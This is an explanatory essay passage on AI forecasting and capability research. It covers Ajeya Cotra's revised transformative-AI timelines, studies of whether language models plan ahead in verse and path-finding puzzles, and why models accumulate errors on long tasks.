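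Cotra credited Shulman and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped found the AI Futures Project, for discussions of what short-horizon training could look like. In her acknowledgement, she did not attribute particular arguments to either man. After she released her model in 2020, Kokotajlo had replaced the inputs he disagreed with and arrived at a median of about 2030.

The case for short horizons also came up in the discussion of Cotra's 2020 draft. One commenter argued that GPT-3 had learned an impressive amount despite being small, having a short horizon and training only on text, so a larger model trained on more than text might manage some transformative tasks even with a short horizon. Someone replied that a horizon is a property of a task, not of a model. Cotra's 2022 argument fits the reply better, because she claimed that the task of speeding up AI research might have a short horizon,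 not that GPT-3's successors would have long ones.

### The evidence she did not accept

Two developments looked to some people like proof that Cotra had been too pessimistic about learning, and she rejected both in a footnote.

The first was few-shot prompting, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. She still objected that a person would grasp such tasks almost at once. A model that translates a sentence into French after seeing two examples already knows both languages. It only has to learn which task it faces, and the horizon of that problem is the time it takes to read the examples. She had not seen anyone use many rounds of instruction and correction to teach language models skills they definitely lacked.

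The second was EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from a couple of hours of play each, which some people cited as evidence that SGD can learn as efficiently as people do. It spent those hours learning how each game responds, for example that the paddle moves left and right or that touching an enemy is fatal, and then chose its moves by using this learned model to search ahead. Cotra therefore compared the two hours with the time a person needs to grasp what is going on, which she put at 15 to 60 seconds, rather than the time needed to play well. One reader thought this unfair, because an adult already has years of experience with moving objects and collisions. The objection has some force if the comparison is meant to test learning from nothing, but EfficientZero is still not an example of meta-learning, because it learned each game separately.

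Cotra would count it as efficient meta-learning if a model trained on a number of video games and then learned to play a new one decently after a few hours of experience. She would count it as human-like efficiency from SGD alone if a model performed well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

Her forecasts later moved because of a different kind of progress. METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who already have the relevant skills, and a model can succeed at those tasks with knowledge from pretraining. Finishing a day's programming therefore does not show that a model can learn an unfamiliar game in an afternoon. On the second test, developers have moved in the opposite direction. Reading just the 134 billion tokens of agent records in *No Second Run* would take a person more than 1,300 years. A model might still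 pass Cotra's tests, but rising ability at long tasks does not show that it would, and her argument since 2022 has not depended on models passing them.

### The GPT-N anchor

Cotra's third reason was a change in how her model accounted for horizon length. Her short band had a median H of about 32 subjective seconds, while a pure language model has a horizon of about one second. Even her most optimistic neural-network hypothesis therefore assumed about 32 times as much training compute as a language model of the same size would need.

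In 2022 Cotra gave significant weight to a separate hypothesis, which she called GPT-N, that the compute needed for a transformative model is close to that of "just scaling up language models to brain-ish sizes". The developer could still do other kinds of training. She thought the most likely version included some reinforcement learning that needed several orders of magnitude less data than the original training run.

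The effect on the date depends on how quickly the affordable amount of compute grows. Reducing H from 32 seconds to one saves a factor of 32, which is five doublings. Three trends in Cotra's 2020 model contribute to growth after 2025:

- The price of a given amount of computing halves every 2.5 years, which adds 0.4 doublings a year.
- Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, which adds 0.5.
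- Better algorithms halve the compute required under the short-horizon hypothesis every three years, which adds 0.33.

Together these give 1.23 doublings a year, so five doublings take about four years. Cotra capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. Once spending reaches the cap, the rate falls to 0.78 doublings a year, and the same five doublings take more than six years.

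Effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, has grown much faster than Cotra expected. In a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the yearly growth she had expected from 2020 with estimates of the actual growth.

| Assumed growth in effective compute | Doublings per year | Time saved by cutting H from 32 seconds to 1 |
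|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model after 2025, spending at its cap | 0.78 | 6.4 years |
| Cotra's model after 2025, spending still doubling every two years | 1.23 | 4.1 years |
| 3.6-fold a year, Cotra's expectation according to Alexander | 1.85 | 2.7 years |
| 10.7-fold a year, the later estimate | 3.42 | 1.5 years |

These savings assume a forecaster who moves entirely from the middle of the short band to GPT-N. Cotra gave the new anchor only part of her weight, so it moved her median by less. Her judgement about efficient learning, which led to the GPT-N adjustment, affects the date more than the adjustment itself because it bears on whether long practice is necessary at all. Going from 8.8 hours, the middle of her medium band, to one second cuts the required training compute by a factor of about 32,000, or 15 doublings. At 1.23 doublings a year, that is 12 years.

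### The smaller adjustments

Several of Cotra's other reasons had little to do with horizons. She had originally extrapolated past trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. Shulman pointed out that these trends depend on one another, because profitable AI attracts investment in research, and AI may do some of that research itself. Cotra also credited Tom Davidson's work on this. In 2023, Davidson published a version of her model that included AI's contribution to its own improvement. According to Astral Codex Ten, his version moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043.

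Cotra also corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. The correction combines three factors, 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which multiply to a little over nine, or 3.2 doublings. At her model's growth rate after 2025, it shifts the forecast by about two and a half years, more than half the shift that would come from moving completely to GPT-N.

Cotra put the performance of actual models lower on her list of reasons. In her 2020 model, she had assumed an 80% chance that scaling up existing methods would eventually work. Two more years without a clear failure made her modestly more confident, but she had mostly expected that result. Progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' predictions, which she counted as a reason for an earlier date, but she was unsure how much weight to give it.

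Some evidence pointed the other way. She was surprised that companies had not found more lucrative uses for language models, such as assistants that write email or do simple shopping. The 2022 Chinchilla result also showed that the ideal amount of training data grows in proportion to a model's size. A model with ten times the parameters would therefore need ten times the data, rather than about six times under the rule in her report.

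The discovery of a more efficient way to train models gave Cotra a reason to forecast transformative AI later, which readers found strange. The discovery reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of prediction accuracy. But Cotra had fixed the size of the model by reference to the brain, and a model of that size now needed more data. Her method relied heavily on the brain as a guide to size. She judged the reasons for a later date to be much weaker than those for an earlier one.

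She also distrusted her own adjustments. A large revision would make her earlier work look worse, which gave her a motive to revise her forecast too little. But most of her friends already expected transformative AI soon, and she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and hardly any that they were too early.

### What went wrong with the 2020 forecast

By the time of Alexander's retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, even 2040 looked late to many forecasters. He put the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, and he attributed the model's median in the 2050s to its underestimate of algorithmic progress. Drawing on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, which used Epoch AI data, he reported that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, and they became about three times as efficient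 a year. When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's version of the model, the result was 2030.

Cotra had warned in 2020 that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark they can target directly. Alexander argues that she should have shortened it instead. Later research found that the measured pace differs by a factor of about ten between easy tasks such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard tasks at the frontier.

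He thinks the horizon hardly mattered to the error. The high and low anchors roughly cancel, so a model that uses only the middle one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date as the full weighted average. That is a fair defence of the average, but the horizon still matters to someone deciding which band is right, because the medians of the short and long bands differ by a factor of ten million. At Cotra's expected growth of 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap takes between 12 and 13 years. At 10.7-fold it takes about seven, because fast algorithmic progress shrinks any disagreement about compute when it is measured in years.

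Alexander also concludes that METR's results rule out the "seconds" anchor, because models had moved past tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. He confuses Cotra's training horizon with METR's task time horizon. A model that learned to do day-long tasks mainly from next-token prediction would support the short band.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Cotra has since made forecasts that can be checked within a year. In December 2024 she predicted AI's progress during 2025, and later found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

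Her next forecasts went wrong within weeks. In January 2026, the longest task time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year, a rate that would put it somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she raised her median to 24 hours in case the trend was speeding up, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

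Cotra, who by then worked at METR, treated the 12-hour estimate as rough. Its 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. But the test included 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In March she guessed that the horizon on such tasks would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

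The next measurements came in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27-hour horizon is close to Cotra's January median and far below her March guess. But METR had switched to new, harder tasks, so the result is an imperfect test of both forecasts.

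Cotra also adds a new argument in her March correction, that longer tasks are generally easier to divide. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, since each step depends on everything before it. A day's work on a simple browser game divides a little better. A month-long project often benefits from a written plan and separate pieces, and a project that would take one person years nearly always has to be split up. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Some agents would plan and assign the work, others would carry it out, and all would keep records so that none had to remember the whole project.

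This extends the hope in Cotra's 2020 report that breaking up tasks would shorten the training horizon. If it works, no model has to practise a year-long project from start to finish. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra doubted that it would work completely. Teams work better when everyone understands the larger purpose, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might itself be a two-month task. But agents can do far more planning and documentation than people would tolerate, and at low cost, so Cotra thought the method might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

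In January Cotra had given a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research and development without people by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this was rather high. After the February result she again thought 10% was about right, although AI still seemed worse than human researchers at research judgement and creativity. She thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026.

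Cotra's 2022 argument requires only AI that speeds up AI research many times over, not full automation. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) discusses a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert to a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. That is well short of the manyfold acceleration in Cotra's revised definition, but faster than the group had expected. Kokotajlo, one of its members, had recently put a 50% chance on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. The whole group now expects that point in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate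 slowdown.

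## Do next-token predictors learn to plan ahead?

Planning, in the narrow sense that researchers can test, means choosing the current token because of a later one. A poet plans in this sense when she decides to end a line with "rabbit" and leads up to it with a remark about hunger. A programmer plans further ahead when he picks a file format on Monday because of a feature due on Friday. Several studies have found the poet's kind of planning inside language models, over about eight tokens. But a simple path-finding puzzle shows that next-token training can leave a model unable to make a choice that depends on what comes later, even with plenty of data.

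### What would show that a model is planning

A model could produce a rhyming couplet without planning it, by writing most of the second line and only then picking any word that rhymes. Researchers therefore examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token as it processes a text. One tool is a probe, a small program trained to predict something from the activations, such as the word the model will write eight tokens later.

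A successful probe is weak evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read off many of the later numbers, but counting in twos takes no planning. They therefore set two stricter conditions. Forward planning requires a representation of a later word that causes the model to write that word, so that altering the representation changes the word. Backward planning requires the same representation to shape the words in between so that they lead up to the later word.

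When a model reaches "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent Austin, and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning only, because "is" comes next whatever the capital's name.

Choosing between "a" and "an" is about the smallest case in which predicting the next token can require planning ahead. In the LessWrong post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, an interpretability researcher considers a model that is asked what to call a person who studies the stars. The answer begins with "An", and to predict that token the model has to anticipate "astronomer". The example also explains how immediate feedback can teach planning. The writer of the training text had the noun in mind when she chose "a" or "an", so if a model fails to anticipate the noun, training corrects it at the article,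 before the noun has appeared.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of planning more than a word or two ahead comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers say they had guessed that the model was writing word by word, without much planning ahead.

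The researchers built a more readable copy of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. They traced which features strengthened which others, then checked the result by altering the same features in the real model. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

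Altering these features changed the verse. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they suppressed the rhyming sound instead, the line ended with "jaguar", according to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*. They also inserted unrelated words. After a first line about moonlight, the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With a feature for "green" switched on at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. (One of the published successes for "rabbit" in fact ends in "hare".)

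The study also found backward planning. The "rabbit" features strengthened features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" mid-line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model dropped the comparison and wrote about "a powerful habit". In the example they tested token by token, altering the features worked only at the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They estimate that the tool gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their published cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not as a measure of how common it is. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had also been post-trained, so the study cannot show that next-token prediction alone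 taught it to plan rhymes.

### Deliberate preparation or a by-product

A year earlier, in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked whether next-token training rewards a model for preparing for later tokens. In principle it can, because when a transformer predicts the 50th token of a passage, it reads activations it computed at earlier tokens. If the prediction is wrong, training adjusts those earlier computations too. Training can therefore reward a calculation at the 40th token that does nothing for the 41st but helps with the 50th. They call this "pre-caching". The alternative, which they call "breadcrumbs", is that whatever helps with the next token also happens to be useful later, without the model preparing for it.

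They separated the two by training some models "myopically", blocking the corrections that normally flow from later predictions to earlier computations. A myopic model can still use the results of its earlier computations, but it is never trained to make them useful for later predictions. The rise in loss compared with ordinary training measures how much pre-caching helps.

The first test was an artificial task designed to require preparation. At each position the model received a random number. It usually had to repeat the number, but sometimes it had to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. A tiny network struggles to do ten such calculations at once, but it can easily do one at each position and store the result for later. With ordinary training, the model learned the easy method even when only 1% of positions required the sum, which meant a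 stored result had about a 90% chance of never being needed. The ordinary model's error was 0.096. The myopic model's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 it would get by always answering zero.

Ordinary language gave a different result. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on passages of 64 tokens had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which suggests that breadcrumbs account for most of this benefit in small models.

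The gap widened with size in a second set of models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models prepare more. But they started from models that had already had ordinary pretraining, so some of the gap may reflect how much each model had to relearn.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs account for Google's Gemma 2. Its experiment used simple predictors trained to guess words up to five tokens further ahead from the model's activations. These predictors relied more on features that directly helped Gemma 2 predict the next token than on features it had learned because they helped predict later tokens.

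These experiments average over ordinary text, in which most words need no preparation, so they could miss planning that happens only in certain places, such as the end of a line of verse. They also test whether a model prepares for later tokens, which is weaker than planning. A model can store a sum for a later token without the sum affecting anything it writes in between.

### How planning changes with model size

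Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose the right article. The two smallest models always chose "a", the more common article. Performance on "an" rose steadily through the middle sizes, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose it correctly more than 80% of the time.

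They also found features for the noun that were active before the article. Switching these features off where a model had succeeded made "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. This suggests that those models had a weak form of the mechanism. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", which the models tended to choose anyway.

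Another test shows that a model can develop forward planning, or computing a later token in advance, before it can use that token to choose earlier ones. Given a sentence in which there were five dogs and four left, a model should continue with "is 1". Models below 14 billion parameters could work out the number but did not use it to choose the verb, so they produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

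The same models planned much less in verse. The largest produced an exact rhyme for about 60% of first lines, but it mostly seemed to begin the second line with little planning and, near the end of that line, retrieve the sound to match from the first. When the researchers altered the representation of that sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words in between changed too, but they did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words did. The researchers concluded that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model, though that model sometimes prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

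Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, which studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over many lines ending in one sound, subtracted the average for lines ending in another, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token near the end of a couplet's first line. The model then generally produced the new rhyme about as often as it rhymed without the intervention. For example, Gemma 2 originally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

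They then tested whether the middle of a line leads up to its ending. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. If the model had chosen the rhyme only at the end, the earlier words should give little hint of it. In every model, the replacement belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. The models included base versions, so the ability does not depend on instruction tuning, although instruction-tuned versions rhymed better.

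The disagreement between the two studies depends partly on where researchers intervene. Maar and colleagues got consistent effects by altering activations at the last word of the first line. This would affect a model that plans its rhyme, but it would also affect one that improvises until the end of the next line and then looks back for a word to rhyme with, because it would find the altered activations there.

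Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tried to tell these apart by intervening at the line break instead. They tested 14 Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. They gave a model a first line ending in "fear" and copied its activations at the line break. They then gave it the same line ending in "fright" and inserted the copied activations as it continued the poem. If the model had stored its rhyme at the line break, the second line should now rhyme with "fear".

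Only Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters responded strongly, switching to the other rhyme in 63% of attempts. This estimate is based on five pairs of lines and has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. The smaller Gemma models and the 70-billion-parameter Llama showed essentially no effect. At the line break, probes could still read information about the coming rhyme in the largest model of every family, though most of these models did not use it. Probes read this information more clearly in larger models than in small ones.

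Size helps, but it does not alone determine whether a model plans, since a 27-billion-parameter model planned in a way that a model more than twice as large did not. The fill-in test still suggests that even small models choose words that lead up to their rhymes to some extent. But they could do so by selecting the rhyme only a few words before the end of the line, which would be early enough to produce a lead-up such as "Bathed in a golden".

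The distances in all these experiments are short. In Ma and Rui's study, the rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break. When they trained probes on general text instead of couplets, the probes' predictions eight tokens ahead were no better than guesses based on how common each word is.

### The path-star task

The main experimental case against next-token prediction as a way to teach planning is a puzzle in which the model has to make only one choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a graph in which several arms leave one starting node. A small version looks like this:

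```
7 → 12 → 40 → 3
7 → 25 →  8 → 61
7 → 33 → 19 → 54
```

The model receives the nine connections in random order, not grouped by arm ("19 to 54, 7 to 25, 12 to 40" and so on), along with the start, 7, and a goal, say 61. It must write the arm that leads to the goal: 7, 25, 8, 61. A person would solve this by working backwards from the goal. The only connection into 61 comes from 8, the only connection into 8 comes from 25, and 25 is next to the start.

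Language models learn such answers by teacher forcing, which means they predict each token from the true preceding tokens rather than from their own earlier output. When the model has to predict 8, its input already includes the previous node, 25. It only needs to find the connection that begins with 25 and copy the other end. It can predict 61 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

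The trick fails for the first step, because three connections begin with 7. To choose 25, the model has to trace the whole arm back from the goal. Learning to predict each node on the arm could have trained one stage of this tracing, but the model already predicts the later nodes perfectly by copying, so they provide no further training signal. That leaves only the first step to learn from, and the model gets it right only if every stage works. If the model could try ten possible operations at each of four stages, only one of the 10,000 combinations might work, and getting three stages right would not improve its prediction.

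Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two models from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2, using 200,000 graphs of each shape. The models learned the training graphs almost perfectly, except that some could not fit the 20-arm graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, they did no better than guessing. The small transformer chose correctly 49.8% of the time with two arms, 19.1% with five, and 8.1% with ten. Mamba, which is not a transformer, failed in the same way, so the problem is not limited to transformers.

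Two further tests supported the explanation. In the first, the researchers gave trained models a random first step, which often led away from the goal. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed the wrong arm to its end in 96% to 100% of cases. In the second, they supplied the correct first step, and the small transformer completed arms of up to 40 nodes with almost no loss of accuracy. The failure is therefore separate from the errors that accumulate when a model reads its own output.

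A model that guesses among five arms has a loss of 1.61 nats on the first step and almost none on the others, so nearly all of its loss falls on the one token that matters. Its signal that it is wrong is therefore strong, unlike the faint signal in the story about the left-handed gardener, but it has no gradual way to improve.

### Attempts to fix the failure

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two remedies. One was to reverse the answer, so that the model wrote 61, 8, 25, 7. Each node then follows from the one before, so the model never has to choose. The other was "teacherless" training, in which blank tokens replace the true answer in the model's input, so the model has to predict every node of the arm from the graph alone instead of copying from the previous node. The table gives the results for the pretrained GPT-2. Arm lengths include the starting node.

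| Graph | Guessing | Ordinary training | Teacherless | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

Training on the reversed answer worked in every case, which shows that the model had the capacity to solve the puzzle. Teacherless training taught GPT-2 to look ahead on four of the six graphs, including one with two arms of ten nodes, but failed completely on the largest. Models trained from scratch almost never learned this way. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also describes the teacherless method as inconsistent.

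Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same failure affects ordinary writing. They imagined a story in which Bob betrays his friend Alex and later turns out to have been a double agent. A model can learn to predict this explanation from the betrayal, which is already on the page, but it may never learn that the author wrote the betrayal to set up the explanation. Such a model would write arbitrary twists and then invent explanations for them. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this, and they acknowledged that the failure might not extend to everyday text or to much larger models.

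Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputed the broader claim. He first confirmed that small transformers cannot learn the original puzzle, even with a constant supply of new graphs and only nine nodes in each. He then made it learnable through several separate changes, most of which kept ordinary next-token prediction:

- He hid or scrambled some of the earlier nodes in the answer during training, so that the model sometimes had to trace several connections at once.
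- He sometimes asked for the route to a node partway along an arm. The model could learn to trace one connection, then two, and eventually the whole arm.
- He mixed arms of different lengths, which also gave the model easy cases to start from.
- He trained the model on branching trees and tested it on the original star-shaped graphs.

Another change departed further from standard training by requiring the model, at every step, to rank all the remaining nodes of the correct arm in order and above the nodes of the other arms. This worked better than the two simpler methods he tried for predicting several future tokens.

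In several of these experiments, the models learned the puzzle even though the copying trick was still available. Frydenlund concluded that copying is not the whole cause of the failure. He thinks the original puzzle is hard because it is so uniform. Every example requires the full trace, and nothing in the training data breaks it into easier parts. Real text contains problems of many lengths and difficulties, so he expects the failure to be absent or much weaker there.

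Frydenlund also questioned whether the puzzle tests planning. In one experiment, the model had to pair the first node of each arm with its last node before giving its answer. It learned to list the first nodes in the right order but usually could not find the matching last nodes, and only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task. Pairing the nodes only requires following connections, not making a choice, so he attributes the difficulty to reconstructing the arm. This distinction helps in finding a remedy, but the failure still matters for planning because a model has to work out where an option leads before it can choose it for that reason.

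His results refute the claim that next-token training cannot learn the puzzle, but they do not show that it learns to look far ahead. He used graphs with two to five arms of 5 to 15 nodes, and every method performed worse as the graphs grew. He reports that Saparov and colleagues met similar limits when they trained models to search more general graphs.

Other researchers have changed the model or the data. Frydenlund describes a design by Hu and colleagues that reads a text both forwards and backwards, and one by Yin and colleagues that adds planning tokens containing compressed information about what comes later. *Looking beyond the next token* rearranges the training text and leaves the model unchanged. During training, all three methods give the model some of the information about the ending that the text's author had when writing the beginning.

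### From eight tokens to hours of work

Eight tokens are about six words, or roughly two seconds of reading at the rate Cotra used for subjective seconds. The verified attempts at software tasks in *No Second Run* averaged 91,000 tokens, more than 11,000 times as long. None of the experiments on verse or articles tested whether a hidden plan can last for even one paragraph. The growth with model size does not justify projecting to such lengths either, because the results differ so much between model families and come from only one or two kinds of task.

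A rhyme is also unusually easy to plan. The preceding text determines where the rhyme must fall and what it must sound like, and many words will fit. In a software project, however, the right choice now may depend on a fault that nobody has discovered yet.

Long tasks do not necessarily require long hidden plans, because a model can write its plan down. Each later step then depends on text the model has already written, and next-token training can teach a model to use earlier text, even from far back. In the path-star puzzle, for example, models that had to choose the first step without writing anything beforehand could only guess, while models that wrote the route backwards from the goal almost always got it right.

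But a model has to learn to write useful plans, and that depends on what its training text contains. Frydenlund gave some of his models room to write out the nodes of the correct arm in any order before answering. Writing them from the goal backwards would have made the puzzle easy, but the models learned to do this only when the training examples spelled it out. Suppose the author of a large program chose its database because of a feature she added a year later, but never wrote down her reason. A model trained on the program can predict much of the later code from her choice of database, just as it can follow an arm after seeing the first node, but it may still learn little about why she made that choice.

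Nobody has shown how often today's largest models plan ahead on real text. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan even in their simplest task. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model continues from there. They expect that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output may face more pressure to plan, because those models must continue from the words they generate.

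## Why do language models lose their way on long tasks?

A model doing a long task has to build on its own earlier output, including its mistakes. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, prepared a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" for a debate at New York University. (An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, basing each on the tokens before it.) He argued that small errors accumulate until a long answer is almost certain to go wrong. His conclusion follows if a model is equally reliable at every step and never repairs a mistake, but experiments contradict both assumptions. Some also show that a model's reaction to a mistake can do more damage than the mistake.

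### The accumulating-error argument

Suppose a task takes n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task. The model then succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per step, its chance of success falls to 50% after about 69 steps. On a task of 1,000 steps, it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

The 50% point is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, so at 99.9% accuracy it lies near 693. Removing nine-tenths of the errors makes the manageable task ten times longer, although accuracy per step rises by less than one percentage point. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to draw an optimistic conclusion from LeCun's assumptions. Their formula gives the accuracy a model needs each time its 50% point doubles:

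| Steps at 50% success | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per step | 50% | 70.7% | 84.1% | 91.7% | 95.8% | 97.9% | 98.9% |

The first doubling of task length requires a gain of 21 percentage points, while the last requires a gain of only one. Scores on short tests can therefore seem to level off while the length of the tasks a model can finish keeps growing exponentially.

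Fixing errors has the same effect as avoiding them. If a model with 99% accuracy notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, it does about as well as a model with 99.9% accuracy that fixes none. Software work gives a model many chances to fix its mistakes, because failed tests and error messages expose them.

Most tokens also don't determine whether an attempt succeeds. About 55% of the software attempts in *No Second Run* succeeded, and these averaged 91,000 tokens. If every token had the same independent chance of ruining an attempt, that chance would have to be roughly 1 in 150,000. Two competent programmers would choose different words far more often than that. An unusual variable name usually does no harm, but deleting the wrong file might. The argument therefore makes more sense for consequential steps than for tokens.

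### Carrying out a plan without having to make one

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. Their task gives the model the plan and all the knowledge it needs, so that any failure would come from carrying out the steps. The model receives the knowledge as a dictionary that gives common five-letter words values between −99 and 99. Each turn then supplies the next step of the plan by naming a word, and the model has to look up its value and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 42 and "chair" is −17, the correct totals are 42 and then 25.

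The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right every time, but by turn 15 even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of having gotten every total right so far. Larger models lasted for many more turns than small ones, although the task required no knowledge that the small ones lacked. Taking a majority vote among several answers improved results only slightly, so the larger models' advantage does not seem to come from averaging out random errors.

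Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy might have fallen because the growing transcript was harder to read, or because the model's earlier mistakes in it led to more mistakes. To separate these possible causes, the researchers rewrote the transcript with a chosen proportion of wrong answers and tested the model at turn 100.

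Both causes contributed. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the transcript had no errors. It dropped further as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect they call "self-conditioning". They suggest it comes from next-token training. A document with several wrong sums probably contains more of them, so a model that has learned to continue documents realistically will tend to add another. Teacher forcing also gives the model no practice at recovering from its own errors.

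Increasing model size solved only one of these problems. Models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the transcript had no errors, but they still got worse when it contained errors. The researchers report that self-conditioning increased with model size.

Explicit reasoning did remove the effect. When the Qwen3 models could write out their reasoning before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of plausible continuations. They also worked out each turn without referring to earlier ones, and the transcript did not include their old reasoning. The experiment does not show which of these differences matters. Asking for reasoning was not always enough. After a series of bare answers,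 the Gemma 3 models did not follow the instruction to think step by step and gave another bare answer.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words whose values a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 failed at two words. DeepSeek R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed about 200, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and GPT-5 managed more than 1,000. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one fatal error every 4,500 steps.

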